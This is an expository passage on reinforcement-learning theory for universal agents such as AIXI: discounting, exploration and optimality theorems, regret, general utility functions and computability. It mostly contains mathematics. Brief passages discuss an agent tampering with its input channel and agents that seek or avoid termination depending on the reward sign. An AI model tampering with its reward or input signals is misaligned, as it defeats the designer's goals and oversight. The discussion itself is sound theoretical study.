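The two measures also treat late mistakes differently. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between an arm that always pays 1 and an arm that always pays 0, and pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its average reward tends to 1. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, its value drops to about 0.95 at every mistake, while under the quadratic discount a mistake at step k lowers the value by only about 1/(k+1). An owner who needs the agent to be reliable at every step has reason to prefer geometric discounting,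 even though its value does not converge to the average reward here.

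## Whether an agent with a growing horizon can learn to act well

Hutter's theorems on average reward treat the rewards as given. An agent that does not know its environment must also learn which actions produce them, and trying an unfamiliar action usually means getting less reward now in exchange for knowledge that increases reward later. The discount therefore affects how much an agent explores. A growing horizon ensures good learning in some well-behaved environments, but over all computable environments it can make learning harder, because the agent has to explore for longer at a time.

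### Settling on the worse arm

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5 on every pull. The other arm pays 1 or 0, and the player thinks its chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The player maximises expected discounted reward with discount factor γ = 0.95.

The player starts with the uncertain arm, which has the same expected reward as the safe arm and also provides information. After one failure, the probability that the uncertain arm is good falls to 1/10, but another pull is still worthwhile. After two failures in a row, it falls to 1/82. The expected immediate reward from a third pull is 0.39 less than from the safe arm. If the uncertain arm is good, it earns 0.4 more than the safe arm at every later step, and those steps together have 19 times the weight of the present one. The expected future gain is at most 0.4 · 19/82 ≈ 0.09, so the player switches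 to the safe arm. The safe arm reveals nothing about the uncertain one, so the calculation never changes and the player never goes back.

The player abandons the uncertain arm as soon as failures outnumber successes by two. This happens to a good arm with probability 1/81. A higher γ makes the player more persistent, but for every γ below 1, some finite losing streak is enough to make the player abandon the arm.

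Under the quadratic discount, the steps after step k together weigh k times as much as step k. The loss from another pull stays at 0.39, while its possible benefit grows with k. The player eventually returns to the arm, though not before step 80. If the arm is bad, these visits become rarer, and the share of the player's value lost to them shrinks toward zero.

### Hutter's theorem for ergodic Markov environments

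Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved a general version of this result. He calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in whichever of them is the true one. The Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected value under a prior over the class, is self-optimising under these conditions:

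- Each environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and with transition probabilities that do not change over time.
- In each environment, at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. This is weaker than the usual definition of ergodicity, which requires it of every policy.
- The class is finite or countable, it contains the true environment, and the prior gives every member a positive weight.
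- Rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum.
- The discount is summable, and the ratio γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1.

Power discounts and the near-harmonic discount meet the last condition. The geometric discount does not, because its ratio is always γ.

The proof begins with a crude policy that discards its history at step k, acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities and then follows the best policy for that estimate. If the ratio of successive weights tends to 1, any fixed number of random steps eventually holds almost none of the remaining weight. Under the quadratic discount, 1,000 random steps hold 9 per cent of it at step 10,000 and 0.1 per cent at step 1 million. The random phase can therefore grow longer, making the estimate more accurate, while its share of the remaining weight goes to zero.

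The Bayes-optimal agent must then do well too, because its loss, averaged over its current beliefs, cannot exceed that of the crude policy. If the crude policy's average loss is 0.001 and the agent assigns the true environment a probability of 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 in the true environment. Hutter shows that this probability almost surely does not shrink to zero, so the agent's loss in the true environment shrinks to zero as the crude policy's average loss does.

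Leike notes that this theorem has caused much confusion. The crude policy must do well after the history that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, not just after its own. Hutter's policy meets this condition because it starts afresh regardless of what happened before.

The theorem does not cover AIXI, whose prior includes environments with permanent traps. Such traps can stop an agent from exploring even if the true environment is an ordinary bandit. Leike describes a "dogmatic" prior that moves, say, 99 per cent of each environment's weight to a twin. The twin behaves identically as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, such as always pulling arm A, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An agent that keeps pulling arm A never sees any difference between an environment and its twin, so it still believes that pulling arm B is worth at most 0.01. If arm A gives a reward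 of 0.5, the agent never tries arm B, whatever its discount.

A growing horizon helps in Hutter's class because no punishment there is permanent, and the agent eventually looks far enough ahead to take into account the rewards that follow. To an agent with a fixed horizon, a punishment that lasts for many horizons is almost as bad as a permanent one. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can therefore keep such an agent from ever leaving its current policy, even in ergodic Markov decision processes.

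### Exploration that costs a whole horizon

In his 2004 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI's value approaches the best possible value on average in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that, for any fixed prior over these environments, the Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops exploring in at least one of them.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment where staying put earns 1/2 at every step. Exploring at step t sends the agent down a corridor without rewards, which lasts until only 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. If the agent explores at step 100, the corridor takes 90 steps with γ = 0.95 and 9,900 steps under the quadratic discount.

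The agent must stop exploring after some step. Suppose instead that it entered such corridors infinitely often. Its predictions about its own rewards become accurate with experience, so on late visits it would expect a value close to zero. But the true environment is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every percept, so its weight never falls below its positive prior weight w. Staying put is worth 1/2 in that environment, so the agent's best expected value is always at least w/2, which contradicts a value close to zero.

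A second environment is identical up to that step, but afterwards the exploratory action earns 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so it loses 1/2 at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

A growing horizon helped in the bandit because a pull takes one step however old the agent is. Here the corridor grows with the horizon, so exploring always takes up a substantial share of it. The environment must compute the corridor's length, so the result requires a computable horizon. Every discount in this debate has one except Hutter's universal discount 2^(-K(k)), which the proof therefore does not cover.

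### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether any agent, Bayesian or not, can learn to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

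"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic agent meets the strong standard under any computable discount. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. If an agent goes down for a stretch that holds a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the stretch is at least 1/8 below the optimum. The strong standard requires this gap to shrink to zero, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. A second environment is identical, except that completing such a stretch after step T raises the reward for every further "down" to 1. The agent sees the same rewards as in the first environment, so it acts the same way and never discovers the difference. Its value is then at most 1/2, although 3/4 is available.

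Under the weak standard, the agent may continue such stretches as long as the share of its life they take up shrinks to zero. An agent can meet this standard with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about ln n random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but by step 1 million they have taken up only about 95 steps on average. Each sufficiently long burst has the same positive chance of finding the right sequence of actions, so the agent eventually corrects any mistake in its model that would lose it substantial reward.

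With the quadratic discount, no deterministic agent meets even the weak standard. The proof changes the reward for "down" to 1/4. To find out whether going down repeatedly leads to a higher reward, the agent may have to go down from step t to step 2t, because its horizon is as long as its age. During the first half of this stretch, its value is at least 1/16 below optimal. These steps make up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average gap at that point is at least 1/64. If the agent explores like this infinitely often, the average gap does not go to zero. If it eventually stops exploring like this, it fails in an environment where such a stretch leads to a reward of 1, because going down is then worth at least 5/8 and the agent gets at most 1/2.

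Leike reports two theorems from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis. If the horizon does not grow more slowly than the agent's age t, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal over all computable environments. This theorem covers all power discounts, including the quadratic one, and the near-harmonic discount. If the horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than t, an agent called BayesExp is weakly optimal. It usually follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but has phases in which it tries to learn as much as possible about its environment.

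Lattimore and Hutter also consider replacing the discount with a bound on total reward, as Legg and Hutter proposed. They state without proof that their negative results still hold in that case but their positive result does not.

The practical value of weak optimality is doubtful even where it is possible. No computable deterministic agent achieves it, since an environment can run the agent's program and reward only the actions the agent does not take. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the real world is generally not so adversarial. The positive theorem also gives no bound on how long learning takes. If only one sequence of 14 actions reveals a better option, a burst of random actions finds it with probability 1/16,384. The agent starts only about ln n bursts in n steps, so 16,384 bursts would take about e^16,384 steps.

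The definitions also don't penalize falling into traps. A trapped agent counts as optimal because no action still available to it would do better. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains high rewards. An agent that exploration could destroy, such as a robot near a cliff, may therefore be better off not meeting the standard.

### Agents that toss coins

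The impossibility theorems above do not cover agents that choose at random. The value of a random policy is an average over its future choices, so a long stretch of exploration lowers the value only if the agent is likely to continue it.

Suppose h consecutive "downs" would unlock the better reward. An agent could go down at step n with probability n^(-1/h), so that both this probability and its expected loss tend to zero. But the chance of h downs in a row is about 1/n, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges, such runs almost surely keep occurring. Leike and colleagues still listed strong optimality for random policies as an open question in 2016. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter presented a random agent that they say achieves it if the horizon is bounded.

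Thompson sampling has the best guarantee for growing horizons. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. If the reward predicted by the drawn environment is too high, the agent receives less than expected and learns that the environment is wrong. If the prediction is too low, the agent may learn nothing from it, but it eventually draws a better environment. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the best possible value goes to zero in every countable class of environments. The discount only has to be summable, so the result also covers power and near-harmonic discounts.

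An agent can meet this standard, asymptotic optimality in mean, without meeting the weak one. Suppose an agent with a quadratic discount decides at each step 2^n, with probability 1/n, to explore until step 2^(n+1). The probability of exploring goes to zero, and so does the expected loss. But the agent almost surely explores infinitely many times, and each stretch of exploring raises its average gap by a fixed amount. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard.

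An agent that eventually learns the best action can lose a lot of reward first. In one example, one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of n other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. If the known arm gives 0.96, there are 100 others and γ = 0.95, the Bayes-optimal player always pulls the known arm and gets 0.04 less per step than the best arm would give. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless arms on average before it finds the best one. Even if it dropped each of them after a single pull, it would need almost 1,200 further steps to match the Bayes-optimal player's total undiscounted reward.

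### Regret in forgiving environments

An agent's first choice may be between an action that leads to a reward of 1 forever and one that leads to 0 forever, with no way to know which is which. In that case, no agent can guarantee that its undiscounted regret will grow more slowly than the number of steps m. Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable, as in the earlier result on the regret of the best discounted policy.

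That result is a special case of his theorem that regret per step tends to zero for any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling. The theorem has the same conditions on the discount, including a horizon that grows more slowly than t, which excludes both the near-harmonic discount and power discounts.

Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the discount but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step at its workstation and nothing elsewhere, and a mistake can leave it ten steps away. With γ = 0.95, its best value from there is 0.6 instead of 1, however long it has been running. Under the discount e^(-√k)/√k, whose horizon grows like √k, the same mistake lowers its best value by about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1 million.

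Leike warns that the theorem can fail if the horizon grows in proportion to t, because the agent might infinitely often spend a constant share of its horizon exploring. But an agent certain to do this would not be asymptotically optimal in mean in the first place.

A small change to his proof in fact covers power discounts. Regret after m steps ignores everything later, so we can let the comparison policy switch to the best discounted policy after step m. In a recoverable environment, its value from then on is at most η below the agent's, where η is as small as we like if m is large enough. From any late step t up to step m, its discounted reward can therefore exceed the agent's by at most 2ηΓ_t. Adding up scaled copies of the discount, as in Hutter's proof that a convergent value settles the average, turns this into a bound on the regret. Apart from a constant for the early steps, it is

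2η · (m + Γ_(m+1)/γ_m).

For the quadratic discount, Γ_(m+1)/γ_m is exactly m, so the regret per step is eventually little more than 4η. For other power discounts, this ratio is also at most a constant times m.

The near-harmonic discount does fail. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent pulls the bad arm only during the runs used earlier to separate near-harmonic value from average reward. The nth run starts at about step e^(n²) and lasts until the step number has doubled. The agent's value approaches the best possible value, but at the end of each run it has lost at least half of the reward it could have earned.

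Practical algorithms can also let the horizon grow. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) describes a version of Q-learning that runs for any length of time by raising its discount factor γ in stages, which lengthens its horizon. Each time, it also raises all its value estimates by the same amount, so that untried actions still have high estimates. The paper's formulas imply that the horizon grows roughly as the fifth root of the agent's age. Because γ changes as the agent ages, the agent is time-inconsistent.

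### The speed of learning

Most of these theorems don't establish how long learning takes. Problem 5f on Hutter's 2009 list is to determine how fast predictions converge for unbounded horizons. Leike uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions for the entire future, given its own policy, converge to the true probabilities, but this result doesn't include a rate of convergence.

For the universal prior, no computable rate works for the entire future. Suppose the environment returns 1 at every step. After k ones, the agent still gives a weight of at least a constant times 2^(-K(j)) to environments that switch to 0 at a later step j. Its doubt about the whole future is therefore at least a constant times the tail sum of Hutter's universal discount. No computable upper bound on that sum goes to zero, for the same reason that no computable function bounds the universal discount's horizon.

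The agent's doubt also depends on how far it looks ahead. For most ages k, the probability it gives to a change at the next step is no more than the order of 1/k. With a horizon of k steps, its doubt is at least a constant times 1/(log₂ k)², because the horizon always includes a power of two. After a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 1/1,000,000 for the next step and 1/400 for the full horizon.

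A long horizon is less of a problem if there are few states. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) studies decision processes with S states and a total reward of at most 1. One of its lemmas is about the gap between the best achievable value after each step and its expectation just before that step. The expected sum of these gaps is at most 2S, however many steps there are. A universal agent's states are whole histories, so S has no limit and the lemma gives no useful bound.

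### Guarantees by discount

In this table, "optimal" means optimal in the limit. "Refuted" means that a proof or counterexample rules out the guarantee, and "unknown" means that none of the results above settles whether it holds.

| Guarantee | Geometric | e^(-√k)/√k | Power, including quadratic | Near-harmonic | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent is optimal in any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes | refuted | proved | proved | proved | unknown |
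| Bayes-optimal agent is optimal in all computable environments | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted | unknown |
| Some deterministic agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted | unknown |
| Some deterministic agent is weakly optimal in all computable environments | proved | proved | refuted | refuted | unknown |
| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in all computable environments | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
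| Optimality in mean implies vanishing regret per step in recoverable environments | proved | proved | proved by the modified argument | refuted | unknown |

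## Whether values need rewards and discounts at all

All the learning guarantees above are for agents that add up discounted rewards. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Wyeth and Hutter instead let AIXI maximise the expected value of a function of its whole history. Such a function doesn't need rewards, and its definition contains no discount. But it raises the questions of what a history is worth if it breaks off and whether a best policy exists, both of which are easy to answer for discounted sums.

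### A utility for the whole history

A utility function u assigns a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. The discounted reward sum is one example, and the square root of that sum is another. Suppose one policy is certain to bring a discounted total of 0.5, while a second brings 1 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that maximises the expected sum is indifferent between them. An agent that maximises the expected square root prefers the first, because its expected utility is about 0.71 and the second's is 0.5.

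The idea is older than the paper. Alex Mennen's forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) describes an earlier proposal to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the entire sequence of actions and observations. Mennen worried that an agent that cares only about its input would tamper with its input channel if it could. Defining utility over observations doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent still judges results by what it perceives.

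An agent that receives rewards can learn from them what the designer wants. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI's hypotheses as covering reward functions as well as the dynamics of the world, so the agent learns about both. If the agent is given a utility function instead, the designer has to specify in advance how good every possible history would be.

### Histories that stop

Some programs in the universal prior stop printing percepts at some point but run forever. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the designer cannot remove them. They make the prior a semimeasure, in which the probability ν(x) of a finite percept sequence x can exceed the total probability of its one-step continuations. The difference is the semimeasure loss at x. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) states that if such machines read random input, their output probabilities are exactly the semimeasures that a program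 can approximate from below.

Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a program that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin flips forever, as 0s and 1s. The empty string has probability 1, but the strings 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each, so the loss at the start is 1/2. There is no loss after the first symbol.

The loss can be read as a chance of death, meaning that the interaction ends. The utility function must then also assign a value to every finite history. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure determines exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability of stopping at a finite history x equals the loss at x. The agent can therefore calculate an ordinary expected utility.

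The other interpretation treats the lost probability as ignorance. A program that stops producing output makes no further predictions, but the environment continues. The agent therefore has a set of possible distributions, called a credal set, each of which spreads the probability lost at x differently over the infinite continuations of x.

### The Choquet integral

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for turning many expected utilities into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a non-negative utility, it is

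∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to histories with a utility of at least b. For an ordinary probability distribution, this is the usual expected value.

Suppose a policy leads to utilities of 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 of the probability is missing from the start. No infinite history has a utility below 1.

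| Range of b | ν(u ≥ b) | Contribution to the integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The integral is 1.5. Giving the missing 0.4 to the worst outcome yields the same result: 0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.5. This holds in general for the semimeasures in question, so an agent that maximises the Choquet integral maximises its worst-case expected utility. Wyeth's forum post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, which preceded the paper, describes an adversary called Murphy who decides where the missing probability goes.

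If the missing 0.4 means death and death has a utility of 0, the policy is worth 1.1. A third option is Solomonoff normalisation, which scales up the existing predictions until they add up to 1. The policy is then worth 1.1/0.6, or about 1.83.

### An action that pays double but may end everything

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The discount weights are 2^(-t), which add up to 1.

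An agent that always plays safe gets a value of 1. One that always takes the risk receives the reward at step t with probability 2^(-t), so its value on the death reading is

2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + ...) = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3.

The risky and safe actions both have an expected immediate reward of 1, so the whole difference comes from lost future rewards. The chance of ending acts as a second discount, which turns the weights 2^(-t) into 4^(-t). It cannot replace the first discount, because the universal prior also includes environments that give a reward of 1 at every step and never end.

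The discount still determines how much risk the agent accepts. With a geometric discount, the risky action is worthwhile only if its reward exceeds (2−γ)/(1−γ). This threshold is 3 for γ = 0.5, 21 for γ = 0.95 and 101 for γ = 0.99.

On the ignorance reading, the agent considers the worst way the history could continue. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy then has a guaranteed value of 1, and at each step t it gains an extra 1 with probability 2^(-t). After discounting, this adds 1/3, so the Choquet value is 4/3 and the agent chooses the risky policy. It would make the same choice under any discount and for any risky reward above 1.

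The result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list includes 0, the worst continuation gives no reward and the Choquet value drops to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of a discounted sum always equals the standard value if the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0. With Solomonoff normalisation, the agent ignores the danger and values the risky policy at 2.

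### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes the value of every policy equally. This is why theorists can usually assume rewards between 0 and 1 without losing generality. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the assumption matters if environments can end. They prove that for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

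Suppose an agent knows its environment, earns 0.5 at every step, and can take an action that ends the interaction at once (certain death). Continuing is worth 0.5 and ending is worth 0, so the agent continues. If we subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −0.5 but ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the interaction. Martin and colleagues prove for environments in general that the agent avoids certain death under non-negative rewards whenever some action has a positive value, and seeks it under negative rewards whenever it can.

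More generally, adding c to every reward changes a policy's value by c times the expected share of the discount weight that falls within the agent's life. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, this share is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one:

| Safe reward, risky reward | Safe policy | Risky policy, death reading | Risky policy, Choquet value with only these two rewards possible |
|---|---|---|---|
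| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/6 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1, 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

On the death reading, the preference reverses between the first row and the third, although neither row has a negative reward. Bounding the rewards is therefore not enough to determine what the agent does, and the designer must also decide how good the rewards are compared with death. The Choquet value avoids this problem, since the risky policy leads by 1/3 in every row, but it makes the lowest possible reward matter instead.

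Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that prefers to stop existing would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death, and its estimate shrinks as it survives. Suppose it starts with equal belief in the risky environment and in an otherwise identical one that never ends. Each time it takes the risky action and survives, the weight of the risky environment halves relative to the other. After ten such steps the ratio is 1 to 1,024. The agent can never observe evidence for the risky environment, because it would have to observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the path it takes, whatever the true risk.

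This doesn't apply to actions that AIXI avoids. If one action is safe and another leads over a cliff, an agent that always takes the safe one learns nothing about the cliff. So the meaning of the missing probability still matters for actions the agent has not tried.

### Whether missing probability means death

Martin and colleagues support the death reading by arguing that an agent without a new percept has nothing to respond to and so cannot act. They add that a semimeasure can represent any sequence of death probabilities, so the agent needs no explicit concept of death.

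In his earlier post, Wyeth objects that this reading is wrong in both directions. Programs tend to stop after histories with short descriptions, such as a history of exactly a million steps, and most of these have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI might also expect its hardware to be destroyed but its percepts to continue, since it could predict blank input and actions that no longer have any effect.

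These are good reasons to doubt that the loss measures the risk of death, but they don't justify assuming the worst instead. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, though he offers a technical one. A short program can behave normally up to some simple history and from then on choose the percepts that lead to the lowest utility, so the universal prior already gives the worst case substantial weight. But a similar program can choose those that lead to the highest utility, so the argument supports optimism too. A reader replies that an agent cannot improve what it cannot predict, so it should expect only average results in such cases. This lowers the agent's expectations without justifying pessimism.

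Wyeth is more sympathetic to normalisation, which treats the missing probability as unallocated. If only some bits of a sequence are predictable and an adversary picks the rest, the normalised universal distribution can learn the predictable bits, but the unnormalised one fails. However, he and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

A result from August 2026 may make the choice unnecessary. Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* presents a mixture that includes every computable probability distribution and only proper ones. A program can approximate this mixture by revising its answers, which Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured to be impossible. Wyeth developed the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, and it has not yet been peer-reviewed. The result covers sequence prediction and would still have to be extended to environments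 that respond to actions. An agent with such a prior would have no missing probability to interpret, but it would still need a way to keep its total reward finite.

### Why the utility should be continuous

Wyeth and Hutter require the utility to be continuous. This means that for any infinite history, the lowest and highest utilities still possible after its first n steps must both approach the utility of the history itself as n grows. The utility of the agent that waits forever fails this requirement, because its history is worth 0, but however long it has waited, some continuation is worth almost 1.

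If there are finitely many actions and percepts, continuity has a stronger consequence. For every tolerance ε, there is a single step m after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε, whatever has happened before. Call a beginning "open" if two of its continuations differ in utility by more than ε. If there were open beginnings of every length, they would form an infinite tree, because every initial part of an open beginning is also open. Since each point has finitely many branches, the tree would contain an infinite path. Every beginning along this path would have continuations that differ in utility by more than ε, which contradicts continuity.

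The earlier proof that an optimal policy exists then works for any continuous utility, because it requires only that late events make little difference. Here m replaces the shrinking discount weight.

A discounted sum is continuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is summable. Rewards after step m can then change the sum by at most Γ_(m+1), the total discount weight from step m+1 onward, which tends to 0 as m grows. If the discount is not summable, rewards after any step can still add a substantial amount. Rewards also need a bound, because otherwise a single late reward can outweigh everything before it.

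Continuity also implies that the utility is bounded. It guarantees that there is some step m after which nothing can change the utility by more than 1. There are only finitely many possible histories of m steps, so every utility lies within 1 of one of finitely many numbers. This rules out the undefined expected utilities that de Blanc found for unbounded utility functions.

Total reward over a fixed lifetime is continuous because nothing after the last step affects it. Long-run average reward is discontinuous because no finite number of initial steps affects it. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward does not guarantee continuity or a best policy. In the waiting example, total reward never exceeds 1, but there is no best policy. Continuity guarantees a best policy, but a best policy can exist without it. For example, a utility that is 1 if the agent ever reaches a goal and 0 otherwise is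 discontinuous, but if the agent can reach the goal in three steps, doing so is optimal.

### What a program can approximate

No version of AIXI with a universal prior is computable, but some versions are further out of reach than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* classifies them by level. At level 1, a program can compute the policy. At level 2, a program can keep revising its answer until it is correct, without ever knowing when that is. Level 3 requires the same procedure on a machine that can also consult an oracle for the halting problem, and level 4 requires a stronger oracle still. The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter prove to be sufficient:

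| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original value | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive value | 3 | 2 |

Exact optimality is one level harder to compute than ε-optimality because of ties. If two actions have different values, better and better estimates eventually show which is higher, but if the values are equal, the estimates may never show that they are. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can choose either action in that case. The loss need not be permanent, because ε can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate.

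The original infinite-horizon value is another level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy because it counts only histories that never end. It can also lead to strange choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The original value of the first action is 0, so the agent chooses the second. The recursive value counts each reward when it arrives, so it favours the first.

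The levels for the recursive value hold for every summable discount that a program can approximate from below, including geometric, power and near-harmonic discounts and Hutter's universal discount, so computability at this level gives no reason to prefer one of these discounts over another. Leike also constructs a version of the exploring agent BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal and is at level 2.

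A commenter on *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* (2026) asks whether the point of such classifications is to show that a machine built from Solomonoff induction needs no stronger oracle than the induction does. This is true of the nearly optimal AIXI with the recursive value, since Solomonoff's predictions are also at level 2.

Wyeth and Hutter obtain a slightly better result for Choquet values. If a continuous, non-negative utility can be approximated from below, so can its Choquet value and the highest Choquet value that any policy achieves. The estimates then never fall, which level 2 doesn't guarantee. Approximation from below can fail on the death reading if finite histories have arbitrary utilities. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something, so an estimate of the probability that a history has ended may have to fall later. It can also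 fail for the standard value if rewards are negative.

The stronger property has limited use. It doesn't make a nearly optimal agent at level 2 easier to approximate, because such an agent needs only values at level 2. It can, however, help prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges to the ideal. Dividing by the probability of the history so far can destroy the property as the agent learns. But Wyeth and Hutter note that a policy that is best at the start stays best later, except after histories that have probability 0 under that policy.

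### Whether the discount disappears

We can turn any continuous utility back into rewards by giving the agent, after each step, a reward equal to the rise in the lowest utility still possible. These rewards are never negative, and because the utility is continuous, they add up to the utility of the whole history minus the lowest utility of any history. Their expected total is the Choquet value minus the same constant. In Wyeth and Hutter's example with rewards of 1 and 2, an original reward of 2 at step t becomes a new reward of 2^(-t), and an original reward of 1 becomes 0.

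This has the form that Legg and Hutter wanted, an undiscounted sum with an upper limit, but the discount is still there in the size of the rewards. Continuity also means that for every ε there is a step m after which the rewards total at most ε in every history. If ε is half the range of the utility, m is much like an effective horizon. A designer who chooses a continuous utility therefore also determines how quickly the future stops mattering.

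The general approach allows more utilities than discounting does. Suppose an agent has a single goal, and reaching it for the first time at step t is worth 1/t. This utility is continuous because the agent is rewarded only once and the reward shrinks to 0 as t grows. Even 1/ln(t+2) would work. Neither sequence could serve as a discount for an agent that can be rewarded at every step, because those weights need a finite sum.

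A designer who wants a goal reached, no matter when, cannot express this with a continuous utility. As t grows, the utility of reaching the goal at step t must approach 0, the utility of never reaching it, and the designer has to decide how fast. A utility of 1,000/(1,000+t) halves after 1,000 steps, and one of 1,000,000/(1,000,000+t) halves after a million. The designer therefore still has to choose a time scale, now as part of the utility function.

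The practical advantage of the discount is that theorists know much more about it. Hutter's theorems on average reward and the results on exploration depend on how fast the weights fall. Wyeth and Hutter offer no comparable results for general utilities, and point out that convergence guarantees are hard to prove for universal agents. They show which utilities have a best policy and how hard the values are to approximate.

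Wyeth announced the paper in *AIXI with general utility functions*, where he calls it an early conference paper without complete proofs and advises most readers to wait for a journal version. He does not think it is easy to write down a utility that is both safe and useful. There has been little direct response, and a September 2026 copy of the forum's list of Wyeth's posts shows no comments on the announcement.
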